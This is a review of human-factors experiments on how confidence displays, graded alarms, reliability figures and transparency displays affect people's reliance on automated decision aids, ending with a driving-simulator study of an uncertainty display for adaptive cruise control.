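The loss affects their judgement of the automation as well as of the ship. In Lebiere and colleagues' model, a missing cue weakens the comparison between the present situation and past ones. Suppose a drone operator has 24 memories like the driver's, but a screen that doesn't show the weather. With no sign of fog to bring the foggy cases to mind, all 24 count equally, and the operator expects the drone's detector to be right 87.5% of the time. An operator with the same memories who knew about the fog would expect 65%.

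The operator's own surroundings don't show the conditions at a remote vehicle and may mislead, since it can be sunny outside the office and foggy at the vehicle. One person may also supervise several vehicles in different weather. If they spread their attention evenly, as Foroughi and colleagues' participants did, the vehicle in fog will get no more attention than the others.

Live video restores some of what a remote operator is missing, but it often comes from the same camera that the automation uses. A person on the bridge can look out of the window and get a second view of the sea, from a different position and without a dirty lens in the way. If the picture turns grey, a remote operator who has only the video may not be able to tell whether the cause is fog, which will affect every camera on board, or spray on one lens, which another camera could make up for.

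## Confidence displays on decision aids

A remote operator who can't tell fog from a dirty lens might judge the automation more accurately if it displayed a confidence level. Decision aids can do this for each case, with a number, a graph or a phrase such as "somewhat confident". Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps people use the advice better.

### An icing aid with a confidence graph

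McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a neural network aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen had a continuously updated graph of its confidence.

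The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, they were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

In a related experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with no aid, a "status" display or a "command" display. Accurate information from either display helped them handle ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display.

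The confidence graph also had a drawback. Pilots commonly reported that they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Tatasciore and colleagues give the aid's accuracy as 89% when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. If there were only two possible responses, rejecting all low-confidence advice would be a sensible rule because it would lead to the correct choice 75% of the time. If high and low confidence were also equally common, a pilot who accepted only the high-confidence advice would choose correctly in (89% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 82% of cases, compared with (89% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 57% for a pilot who accepted all the advice.

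If a calibrated aid estimated that one of two possible responses had a 25% chance of being right, it would recommend the other. Some of the pilots' gain may therefore have come from correcting advice that a calibrated aid would not have given.

### "Somewhat" or "highly" confident

Tatasciore and colleagues used the task in which a Recommender proposes one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each, and learned the right answer afterwards. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also stated that it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The students learned in training that these phrases meant 60% and 90%, and the researchers arranged the missions to match. In every 100 missions, the advice came out as follows:

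| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly" confident | 45 | 5 |
| "Somewhat" confident | 30 | 20 |

The next table compares students who saw no confidence information with those who did, and then splits the second group's missions by what the Recommender stated:

| | No confidence shown | Confidence shown | "Somewhat" missions | "Highly" missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
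| Correct rejection | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, or in workload, trust or how usable they found the system. But the students who saw the confidence information did use it. When the Recommender was only "somewhat" confident, they took longer, rejected more of the wrong advice and accepted less of the right advice. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, so the information mainly shifted their response bias.

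A shift in bias can still raise accuracy if it follows the automation's reliability, but the students had little to gain from one. They chose correctly in about 83% of practice missions without the Recommender. With the confidence information, they chose correctly in about 82% of missions labeled "somewhat" confident and 88% of those labeled "highly" confident, or 85% overall. If they had accepted all the "highly" confident advice without looking further, they would have been right in 90% of those missions and about 86% overall. Using the label this way could have saved them about ten seconds on half of the missions but added only about one percentage point to their accuracy.

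To vary transparency, the same experiment used extra displays in half the missions to show how the Recommender had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had taken into account. These displays raised d' from 1.81 to 2.15. Correct acceptance rose from 86% to 91%, while correct rejection barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Students also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more.

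Tatasciore and colleagues expected the two kinds of information to work together, with a "somewhat" prompting students to look closely at the Recommender's reasoning. But they found no sign of this in how well students told right advice from wrong. Perhaps the students didn't need a prompt. They had plenty of time and no other task, so they could look at the reasoning on every mission.

### Ratings, odds and words

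A finer confidence scale might be more useful than two labels because it gives more detail. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had people judge whether an image made of coloured dots contained more orange or more blue. The task was hard because the split was 52% to 48%. Before people answered, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its own answer and a rating of how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14".

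The ratings were very informative. Given how the researchers generated them, the chance that the aid was right at a rating of r was

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3r)).

A rating of 0.1 therefore meant 57%, a rating of 0.5 meant 82% and a rating of 2.14 meant 99.8%.

The confidence ratings did not measurably help participants. The aid raised their d' by 0.48 when it gave ratings and by 0.55 in a second experiment when it gave only a colour. The difference of 0.07 had a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.41, so the ratings could have helped a little or done some harm. A third experiment, which used ratings again and added points for right answers, found a similar gain of 0.58.

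Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, which is worse than if they had always copied it. They would have been right about 96% of the time if they had followed the aid whenever its rating was above 0.55, which happened in about 85% of cases, and relied on their own judgment otherwise.

The participants had been told only that higher ratings were more likely to be right, not what a rating of 0.55 meant. They might have made better use of a scale they understood. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this by giving the aid's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in a further experiment as words, with or without a spatial display. A likelihood ratio of 39:1, for example, means a 97.5% chance that the aid is right if both colours are equally common. People performed about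 equally well with all the formats, but well below what the best use of the aid would have allowed.

The choice between numbers and words therefore seems to matter little in this task. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the ratings to save effort, since using them meant reading and remembering a second piece of information on every trial. That would explain why a clearer format didn't help.

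Bartlett's (2018) thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid, but only because they lost almost nothing by ignoring an aid that was nearly useless. People can lose more by underusing a more accurate aid.

### Alarms with several levels

Graded alarms have produced better results. An ordinary alarm is either silent or active. A likelihood alarm system divides alarms into levels, such as a yellow warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a probable one.

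*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared alarm systems with two, three and four stages, counting silence as a stage. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students had learned beforehand how likely each kind of alarm was to be right. When an alarm came, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. A needless repair and a missed fault lost them the same number of points.

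All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each gave 68 alerts:

| System and alert | Number of alerts | Chance of a fault | Repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages: red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages: red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three stages: yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages: red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four stages: amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four stages: yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

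With a two-stage alarm, the students repaired just over half the containers that set it off, and they had no way to tell which ones to choose. With more stages, they repaired every container with a red alarm and far fewer of the others. They made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four.

The students couldn't check a container, so within each level their repairs should have found faults at the rate in the table. This gives an estimate of the errors they would make on average:

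| System | Needless repairs | Missed faults | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Three stages | 10 or 11 | 12 or 13 | 23 |
| Four stages | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Needless repairs fell by a statistically significant amount, but missed faults did not. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of a few faults. The result is still a reason for caution, because in most real systems a missed fault is more serious than a needless repair.

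In theory, the fourth stage should not have helped. When both errors are equally bad, the best policy is to repair a container only if it is more likely than not to be faulty. A student who repaired only the red containers would make 18 errors with either three or four stages. The amber alerts were right exactly half the time, so acting on them led to as many errors as ignoring them. Dividing the yellow warnings may have helped because it made the right decision easier to see. Almost nobody acted on a warning with an 18% chance of being right, but many acted on one with a 29% chance.

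Wiczorek and colleagues also raise the possibility that the students treated the four stages as two, acting on red and amber and ignoring the rest. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber containers would give 34 alerts instead of 68. About two-thirds of the 34 would be correct, but the alarm would miss seven faults instead of one.

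Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey found in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* that both a four-stage alarm and a strict two-stage alarm improved how well the person and alarm together told real problems from false ones. The strict alarm also led to the fewest missed problems of any system, even though it overlooked more of them itself, presumably because people act more readily on an alarm that is usually right. If a designer can accept an alarm that stays silent more often, a better threshold may therefore help more than extra stages.

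People could not check the alarms in the chemical plant. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and ordinary alarms with and without access to the raw data. Students responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms, 43% of which were right. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, and did better at both the alarm task and the other task. Access to the raw data improved decisions about alarms with either system. It took time from the other task only with ordinary alarms, perhaps because people with graded alarms could save their checks for the uncertain cases.

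Graded alarms do not always help. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit from them over ordinary alarms when checking became more demanding. Colcombe tested two- and three-stage cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft while people also steered or held information in memory. A low threshold produced many false alarms, which made people worse at the other tasks, and adding a third stage did not make up for the loss.

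### Which reliability figure to show

A designer who decides to give users a percentage still has to choose which one. For a detector, "how often it is right" can mean several things. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three choices with 60 participants, 20 for each. Their less reliable detector gave these results over 50 cases:

| | Threat present | No threat |
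|---|---|---|
| Detector gives an alert | 13 | 11 |
| Detector is silent | 2 | 24 |

From these numbers, a designer could report any of the following:

- overall reliability: (13 + 24) ÷ 50 = 74%
- hit rate: 13 ÷ 15 = 87%, and correct-rejection rate: 24 ÷ 35 = 69%
- chance that an alert is right: 13 ÷ 24 = 54%, and chance that silence is right: 24 ÷ 26 = 92%

The last pair are called predictive values. Like the figures for alarms and silence in the obstacle-detector example, and unlike the other figures here, they measure what the user needs to know, which is how likely an alert or a silence is to be right. Reading the 87% hit rate as the chance that an alert is right overestimates that chance by 33 points. The overall 74% is too high for alerts and too low for silence.

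To calculate the predictive values from the hit and correct-rejection rates using Bayes' rule, a user needs to know how common threats are. Du and colleagues didn't give their participants this figure, so the participants had to estimate it.

Participants steered a drifting circle with a joystick while the detector searched drone photographs for people. They could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the steering task to check the photographs. Each group saw one kind of reliability figure throughout. Everyone used both the detector described above and a better one, which was right 78% of the time when it gave an alert and 97% of the time when it gave no alert.

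| Figure shown | Silence accepted without checking: weaker detector | Silence accepted without checking: better detector | Total score out of 15: weaker detector | Total score out of 15: better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

People who saw hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than those who saw either predictive values or overall reliability, and the scores of those two groups did not differ significantly. They detected threats about as well as the others, but they spent so much time checking cases the aid had not flagged that their steering suffered. Misunderstood definitions are an unlikely cause, because every participant had to calculate their own group's figure correctly before starting.

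The figures did not significantly change how often people acted on an alert without checking it. All groups checked alerts frequently. Participants said that steering was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs, so some of the checking was unrelated to the detector.

Du and colleagues describe the predictive values as a standard for reliance. They argue that if the aid's silence is right 92% of the time, people should leave it unchecked 92% of the time. This is mistaken, because nobody can tell in advance which 8% to check. When silent cases all look alike, checking is worthwhile in all of them or in none. In this task, checking a silent case would find a threat about once in 13 times, so people who hardly ever checked silent cases were probably right, and the predictive values brought people closest to doing this.

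As with the obstacle detector, predictive values depend on how common the hazard is. If threats appeared in 1% of cases instead of 30%, the weaker detector's alerts would be right only 2.7% of the time, and its silence would be right 99.8% of the time. A display that still showed 54% would badly mislead its users. Designers therefore also need the hit and correct-rejection rates so they can recalculate the predictive values for the place where people will use the system.

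Earlier studies that Du and colleagues review broadly fit their result, with exceptions. Wang and others gave participants a device that identified soldiers as friendly or "unknown". Participants relied on the device more appropriately when they were told how often "unknown" meant an enemy. In follow-up work by Neyedli and others, people told friend from foe better when the display combined this likelihood with the identification instead of showing the two separately. But in a study by Fletcher and others, rings showing the likelihood that a sonar return was a target did not help people tell targets from noise.

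### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that several explanations fit at once:

| Study | Share of advice that was right, by confidence level | Could users check? | Another task? | Did confidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 25% (low), 89% (high) | Partly, from how the aircraft responded | Flying | Yes |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 60%, 90% | Yes | No | No |
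| Bartlett and McCarley | From about 50% to almost 100% | Yes | No | No |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 18% to 88% | No | Yes | Yes, fewer needless repairs |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 29%, 88% | In some conditions | Yes | Yes |

The informativeness of the confidence ratings can't fully explain why only some studies found a benefit, because Bartlett and McCarley's ratings were extremely informative and people still gained nothing from them. How users had to act on the ratings seems more important. In all three studies with a benefit, some of the advice was more likely to be wrong than right, so users could simply follow high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. In the two studies without a benefit, even the least confident advice was at least as likely to be right as wrong. Low confidence was then a reason for users to rely on their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement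 is better than the aid's.

To decide that, people need a good idea of how accurate they are themselves, which they may lose when they are tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, military personnel searching for undersea threats stayed about as accurate over more than 24 hours awake, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

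Whether people had another task fits the pattern just as well, since all three studies that found a benefit gave them one and the two that found no benefit did not. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest this to explain their own result. A busy person needs to know which advice to check, whereas someone with spare time can check all of it. Time pressure may work the same way, since the students in the chemical plant had five seconds for each alarm and those choosing vehicles had 25. Colcombe's result counts against this explanation, because the people in those experiments were also busy and the extra alert level did not protect their other work.

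The benefit of displaying confidence depends less clearly on whether users can check the aid. Confidence displays helped when checking was impossible, but Wiczorek and Manzey found the best performance when people had both graded alarms and a way to check them. The number of confidence levels is also a weak explanation for when displays help. Two levels helped the students in one study but not in another, and a continuous rating had no effect in a third.

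The effect of expertise is harder to judge, because only the icing study used professionals, and no study in the table compared them with novices. The pilots' training may have helped them recognise when a response was failing. But students also benefited from graded alarms, so people don't need to be experts to use this kind of information.

Researchers would have to change one feature at a time to separate these explanations. They could repeat the vehicle task with a second job added, or include a confidence level at which the Recommender was usually wrong. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* partly does this by varying both the reliability of the advice and its format, which was a two-level alarm, a four-level alarm or an automated decision for subway baggage checks. However, it had only six people at each level of reliability, too few to show precisely which format suits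 which aid.

Most of these experiments also tested confidence displays under more favorable conditions than they would meet on the road. The researchers generated the advice themselves, so advice labelled "90%" was right 90% of the time. A machine-learning system may keep reporting high confidence in fog after its accuracy has dropped. Suppose the Recommender's advice became right only half the time but was still labelled "highly" confident. If the students responded to the label as they did before, they would accept 18 of the 50 wrong recommendations in every 100 missions, compared with 13 if the label were "somewhat".

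## Showing the conditions and reasoning behind advice

A confidence figure can warn a supervisor that advice is doubtful, but it doesn't show why. It can also leave out the same factors as the advice. If the software has no record of rain on a route, the rain can't lower the confidence figure. A display can instead list the factors the automation used and the effect it predicts for each, an approach researchers call transparency. A supervisor who sees rain on the map but not on the list then has a specific reason to reject the advice.

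### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information automation can give its supervisor into three levels. The SAT model adapts Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which separates noticing things, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. Level 1 is what the automation is doing or proposes to do. Level 2 is its reasoning, including any constraints. Level 3 is the predicted outcome, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

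Suppose a planning aid has to get a vehicle to a search area as quickly as possible. It can send a drone, which has 20 km to cover and flies at 60 km/h in clear air, or a ground vehicle. Fog covers the second half of the drone's route. The screen might show the following (the figures are invented):

| Level | On the screen |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Plan A: send the drone. Plan B: send the ground vehicle. |
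| 2. Reasoning | The drone is faster. Factor considered: fog over the last 10 km of its route. |
| 3. Expected result | Fog cuts the drone's speed from 60 to 40 km/h. Arrival: drone 25 minutes, ground vehicle 28 minutes. |

With level 1 alone, the supervisor can accept or refuse the plan but has nothing to check. Level 2 lets them compare the listed factors with the map. Level 3 lets them check the predicted time of 25 minutes, which is 10 for the clear half of the route plus 15 for the foggy half. An aid that left out the fog would predict 20 minutes. Its advice to send the drone would be right if the ground vehicle needed 28 minutes, but wrong if it needed 23.

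Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels, because a supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposal and the expected result. They don't expect transparency to raise trust, since learning more about a poor system should lower it. Extra information takes time to read, so they favour graphics that people can understand at a glance. In one design they describe, vehicles that would arrive sooner have larger icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. A supervisor can then see why the aid didn't recommend the nearest vehicle.

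Experiments often compare "low", "medium" and "high" transparency, but these labels don't have fixed meanings. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews studies in which the "high" display added predicted outcomes in some cases and uncertainty or further reasoning in others.

### Uncertain inputs and confidence in the advice

The drone's estimated arrival time of 25 minutes is less exact than it looks. If the fog could slow the drone to anything between 30 and 50 km/h, the trip could take from 22 to 30 minutes. The ground vehicle would arrive first only if the drone's speed in fog fell below about 33 km/h. If every speed in the range is equally likely, the chance of that is one in six, so the aid should report 83% confidence that the drone is faster. If the ground vehicle needed 35 minutes, the aid should report 100% confidence, even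 though it would have no more information about the fog.

Uncertainty about an input therefore doesn't always make the advice doubtful. Naming the uncertain input also gives the supervisor information that a figure of 83% doesn't. A supervisor who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and has just heard that the fog is thin can use that knowledge to settle the matter.

Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants chose between two plans for a group of uninhabited vehicles, on eight missions at each level. The aid's preferred plan was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The first display showed only the plans, the second added the reasons, and the third added uncertainty about the inputs, using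 words and semi-transparent symbols.

According to Bhaskara, participants accepted about 76% of the correct advice when the display showed only the plans, 87% when it added reasons, and 89% when it also added uncertainty. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the reasons seem to have produced most of the gain. Trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Higher trust isn't necessarily better, since the aid was right on only five missions in eight. Neither workload nor response time increased.

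Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) used a similar task in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*. Their fullest display showed both an uncertainty and the assumption the aid had made to deal with it, for example that the length of a search was unknown and the aid had assumed a quick one. This gives the supervisor a specific assumption to question. Performance appeared to improve when the display showed uncertainty, but participants found the system less usable. Bhaskara notes that participants accepted correct advice most often with this display, but that the researchers did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn that showing uncertainty may also reduce trust, the opposite of what Mercado and colleagues found.

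Other experiments in Bhaskara's review suggest that showing uncertainty can make a display harder to use. Selkowitz and others had people monitor a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the situation better when they could see the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. Wright and others tested an aid that recommended that a convoy change its route and gave a reason, such as dense fog. Adding the time of the report seemed to make the advice more ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog is less certain than a new one, but the time alone doesn't show whether the convoy should still change its route.

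A range could avoid some of this difficulty. "Drone: 22 to 30 minutes; ground vehicle: 28 minutes" shows how the uncertainty affects the choice, so the supervisor doesn't have to work it out. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges instead of numerical probabilities, but acknowledge that the evidence on how best to show uncertainty is unclear.

### The state of each input

An aid can also show how good its information is. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, using a tool for reassigning surveillance aircraft and similar equipment to new targets. The 17 participants worked without an aid, with a plain decision aid, or with an aid that also showed the mission context. Both aids were right 80% of the time.

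The context covered travel time, exposure to threats and weather, and how well the plan covered the targets. A colour showed how reliable the information on each factor was: green for fully reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor. Bad weather could degrade sensor data, and information became less reliable with age. A red mark beside weather therefore meant that the aid had poor information about the weather, not that the weather was bad.

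When the advice was right, people covered more of the targets than they did manually. When it was wrong, they did worse, but Chen and colleagues report that showing the context removed some of this loss when the task was demanding. The experiment had only 17 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The display also both drew attention to the factors and rated the information about them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colours would have worked on their own. Like a confidence figure, the colours can help only if the system detects that its information has become worse.

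### Transparency with a good adviser and a poor one

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency could reduce both disuse of a less reliable aid and misuse of a more reliable one. They used the task in which a Recommender proposes one of two uninhabited vehicles. Each of 193 participants completed 120 missions with an aid that was right 65% or 90% of the time. Participants didn't know the exact figure, but the instructions described the aid as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable".

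Both displays showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on time, fuel and discoverability. The more transparent display also showed how the aid had reached each score, with a symbol for each environmental factor and the amount the aid had added or subtracted for it. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a 30-minute trip, but the aid adds only 10. On the simpler display, the operator sees a final time of 40 minutes and has to work out the correct total of 44 minutes to find the mistake. On the more transparent display, "+10" appears beside the storm symbol, and the operator only has to compare it with the "+14" on the map.

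Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. A correct acceptance counted only if they got both right. Averaged over the two levels of reliability, the results were:

| | Final scores only | Scores and working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance, with information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

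With the simpler display, participants made significantly fewer correct acceptances when the aid was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the extra disuse that comes with a less reliable aid. But their strict measure also counts accepting the right vehicle as a failure if the participant misjudges the information, so some of the gain may have come from better judgements of the information rather than fewer rejections of correct advice. In an earlier experiment with a swarm of vehicles, which they review, transparency helped people use the aid accurately, but no more with a less reliable aid than with a more reliable one.

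The fuller display did not reduce misuse of the 90% aid. Participants rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. With the fuller display, they rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% aid. This 11-point difference between the aids is less certain than the gain in correct acceptance. Each participant had few chances to reject wrong advice from the 90% aid, because it gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions and still recommended the right vehicle on some of them.

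Although the more reliable aid had a higher misuse rate, it would have led to fewer mistakes if every error had produced a wrong recommendation. In 100 missions, participants would have accepted about 3.5 of the 10 wrong recommendations from the 90% aid and 8.4 of the 35 from the 65% aid. The higher misuse rate becomes dangerous when conditions change. If fog reduced the reliability of the 90% aid to 65% and operators kept checking it as before, they would accept about 12 of the 35 wrong recommendations.

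Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants examined the reasoning less closely when the aid was more reliable. However, the experiment couldn't distinguish people who didn't look at the information from those who looked but didn't understand it. Eye tracking could help separate the two.

### Does more information increase agreement with bad advice?

Detailed reasoning could make wrong advice more persuasive. A bar chart that omits rain looks as tidy as one that includes it, so the supervisor has to notice the missing symbol.

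Some evidence supports this objection. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their team's experiments with the vehicle task. High transparency made people faster and better at accepting right advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues cite other studies in which people became worse at rejecting wrong advice. One explanation is automation bias, in which people use an aid's answer instead of looking at the evidence themselves.

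But in the pooled experiments, transparency also increased sensitivity, which a change in response bias alone would not do. Suppose operators accept 88% of right advice and reject 70% of wrong advice, and a new display raises correct acceptance to 94%. If the display only made operators more willing to accept advice, without changing their sensitivity (d'), correct rejection would fall to about 56%. If correct rejection stays at 70%, operators have become better at telling right advice from wrong. The reasoning displays that students used alongside "somewhat" and "highly" confident advice had a similar effect.

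Even greater agreement with no gain in sensitivity can reduce errors if most of the advice is right. In the same example, this is how it would change the results of 100 decisions:

| Aid's reliability | Extra right advice accepted | Extra wrong advice accepted | Change in all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2 fewer |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 4 more |

The objection is therefore strongest in conditions such as fog, where the aid is wrong more often. It is also stronger where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

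Sometimes an explanation has little effect either way. In an experiment reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants steered a ship and tried to work out which of six other ships was reacting to its movements in a hostile way. An aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also saw a written reason based on the ship's recent movements. The highlighting made people faster and more accurate, but the written reason had little effect on any part of their performance. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not attend to explanations because reading them takes effort they need for the task.

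Gegoff and colleagues think their use of symbols and graphs partly explains why people became faster with the fuller display. But a good layout may not be enough for a busy operator. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has not offset the effects of other work or severe time pressure in earlier experiments. Rovira and colleagues, however, found a benefit in a demanding task, perhaps because a red or yellow mark is quicker to read than an explanation.

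### Letting operators choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues thought people might examine an aid's reasoning more carefully if they had asked for it. They tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

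When students could choose, they selected high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though selecting it carried no penalty and added little clutter to the display. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never selected it. Students in the first experiment selected it more often on missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

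Having the choice did not make students more accurate than either fixed display. In the first experiment, they had to choose before they saw the advice, so they couldn't wait to see whether a recommendation looked odd before asking for the reasoning. In the second, they could ask for it at any time but were still no more accurate.

These experiments were not an ideal test of the idea, because even constant high transparency did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in either one. In the second experiment, high transparency did improve sensitivity in the last of the three blocks of missions for students who used the fixed displays, so students may have needed practice before the extra information helped them. Experienced operators might also choose more wisely.

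Asking for more detail on difficult cases is a good rule only if the aid makes more errors on them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a ship-steering task in which the researchers made the aid err more often on harder problems. But an aid can also leave out an important factor on a problem that looks easy. An operator who asks for the reasoning only when a problem looks hard will miss that error.

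### A simpler aid as a check

Designers can provide a simpler aid alongside a complex one instead of explaining the complex one. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes one of each kind for simulated air traffic control. The simpler aid highlights pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height. Some of these pairs will pass safely, so the controller must decide which need action. The more automated aid prevents a conflict by telling one of the aircraft to climb 1,000 feet.

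An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 compared similar aids, separately and together, with 192 participants. The automation failed once for each person. The table compares three groups with people who had only the more automated aid when it failed:

| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | More automated aid only | 8 points lower |
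| Both | Both aids | 15 points higher |
| Simpler aid only | Simpler aid | 42 points higher |

People with both aids also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighting still worked, but when the highlighting failed too, they did worse than people who had never had it. The researchers suggest participants relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look.

With these figures, adding the simpler aid would reduce missed failures only if it kept working in at least 65% of the cases where the more automated aid failed. This estimate is rough because each person encountered only one failure. If the four groups were equal in size, the 8-point improvement represents only about four people out of 48.

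The simpler aid is therefore most useful if it fails under different conditions than the more automated aid, for example if it uses radar and the other uses a camera.

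## Uncertainty displays for drivers

A driver behind a braking car has only seconds to act, and the gap between the cars keeps changing. Drivers therefore need a display they can understand at a glance or without looking.

### A shape that follows the gap

Seppelt and Lee wanted drivers to see how adaptive cruise control was coping at every moment, not just after it had failed. They put a small screen on the dashboard with a single yellow shape on it. Three quantities controlled the shape:

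- time headway = distance to the car ahead ÷ speed of the driver's car
- relative speed = speed of the driver's car − speed of the car ahead
- time to collision = distance to the car ahead ÷ relative speed

The shape sank towards the bottom of the screen as headway decreased. Its width depended on relative speed, and its height depended on the inverse of the time to collision.

If a driver is travelling at 25 metres per second (about 56 mph), 37.5 metres behind a car that has slowed to 20 metres per second, the relative speed is 5 metres per second, the headway is 1.5 seconds and the time to collision is 7.5 seconds. If the gap shrinks to 15 metres at the same speeds, the headway falls to 0.6 seconds and the time to collision to 3 seconds. The inverse of the time to collision rises from 0.13 to 0.33 per second, so the shape on the display grows taller.

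The inverse of the time to collision suits a display better than the time itself. When two cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, but its inverse is zero. The inverse also rises slowly while a collision is far off and steeply once it is close, much as an approaching object appears to grow.

The shape was a triangle, like a "yield" sign, while the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, and became a trapezoid if the car ahead pulled away. Fixed dashed lines marked a headway of 1.5 seconds and the point where the cruise control reached its braking limit of 0.28 g. When the shape spread past the braking lines, the driver had to brake.

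The display's colour faded from bright yellow to light grey as the rain got heavier. When rain made the radar lose the car ahead, the shape froze, then jumped to its correct position once the signal came back.

### No collisions against five

Twenty-four drivers aged 25 to 40 each made four 20-minute drives in a simulator. Half had the display, and the rest drove without one. On two of the drives they controlled their speed themselves, and on the other two they could switch the cruise control on and off as they liked. Throughout, they listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them.

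The traffic drives included up to 44 events in which the car ahead braked harder than the cruise control. The mildest were barely noticeable. The worst lasted five seconds and, if the driver did nothing, left a headway of 0.9 seconds and a time to collision of 3.5 seconds.

Drivers with the uncertainty display braked more often in these events, and they braked about as quickly in severe events as in mild ones. Drivers without it took longer to react as the events became more severe. They had five collisions, while the drivers with the display had none.

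Seppelt and Lee report a statistically significant difference in collisions (p = 0.025), but their test is an approximation that works poorly with only five collisions. If the display made no difference, all five would still fall in the same group about 6% of the time. One driver could also have had more than one of the collisions. The braking results are more reliable because they come from many more events.

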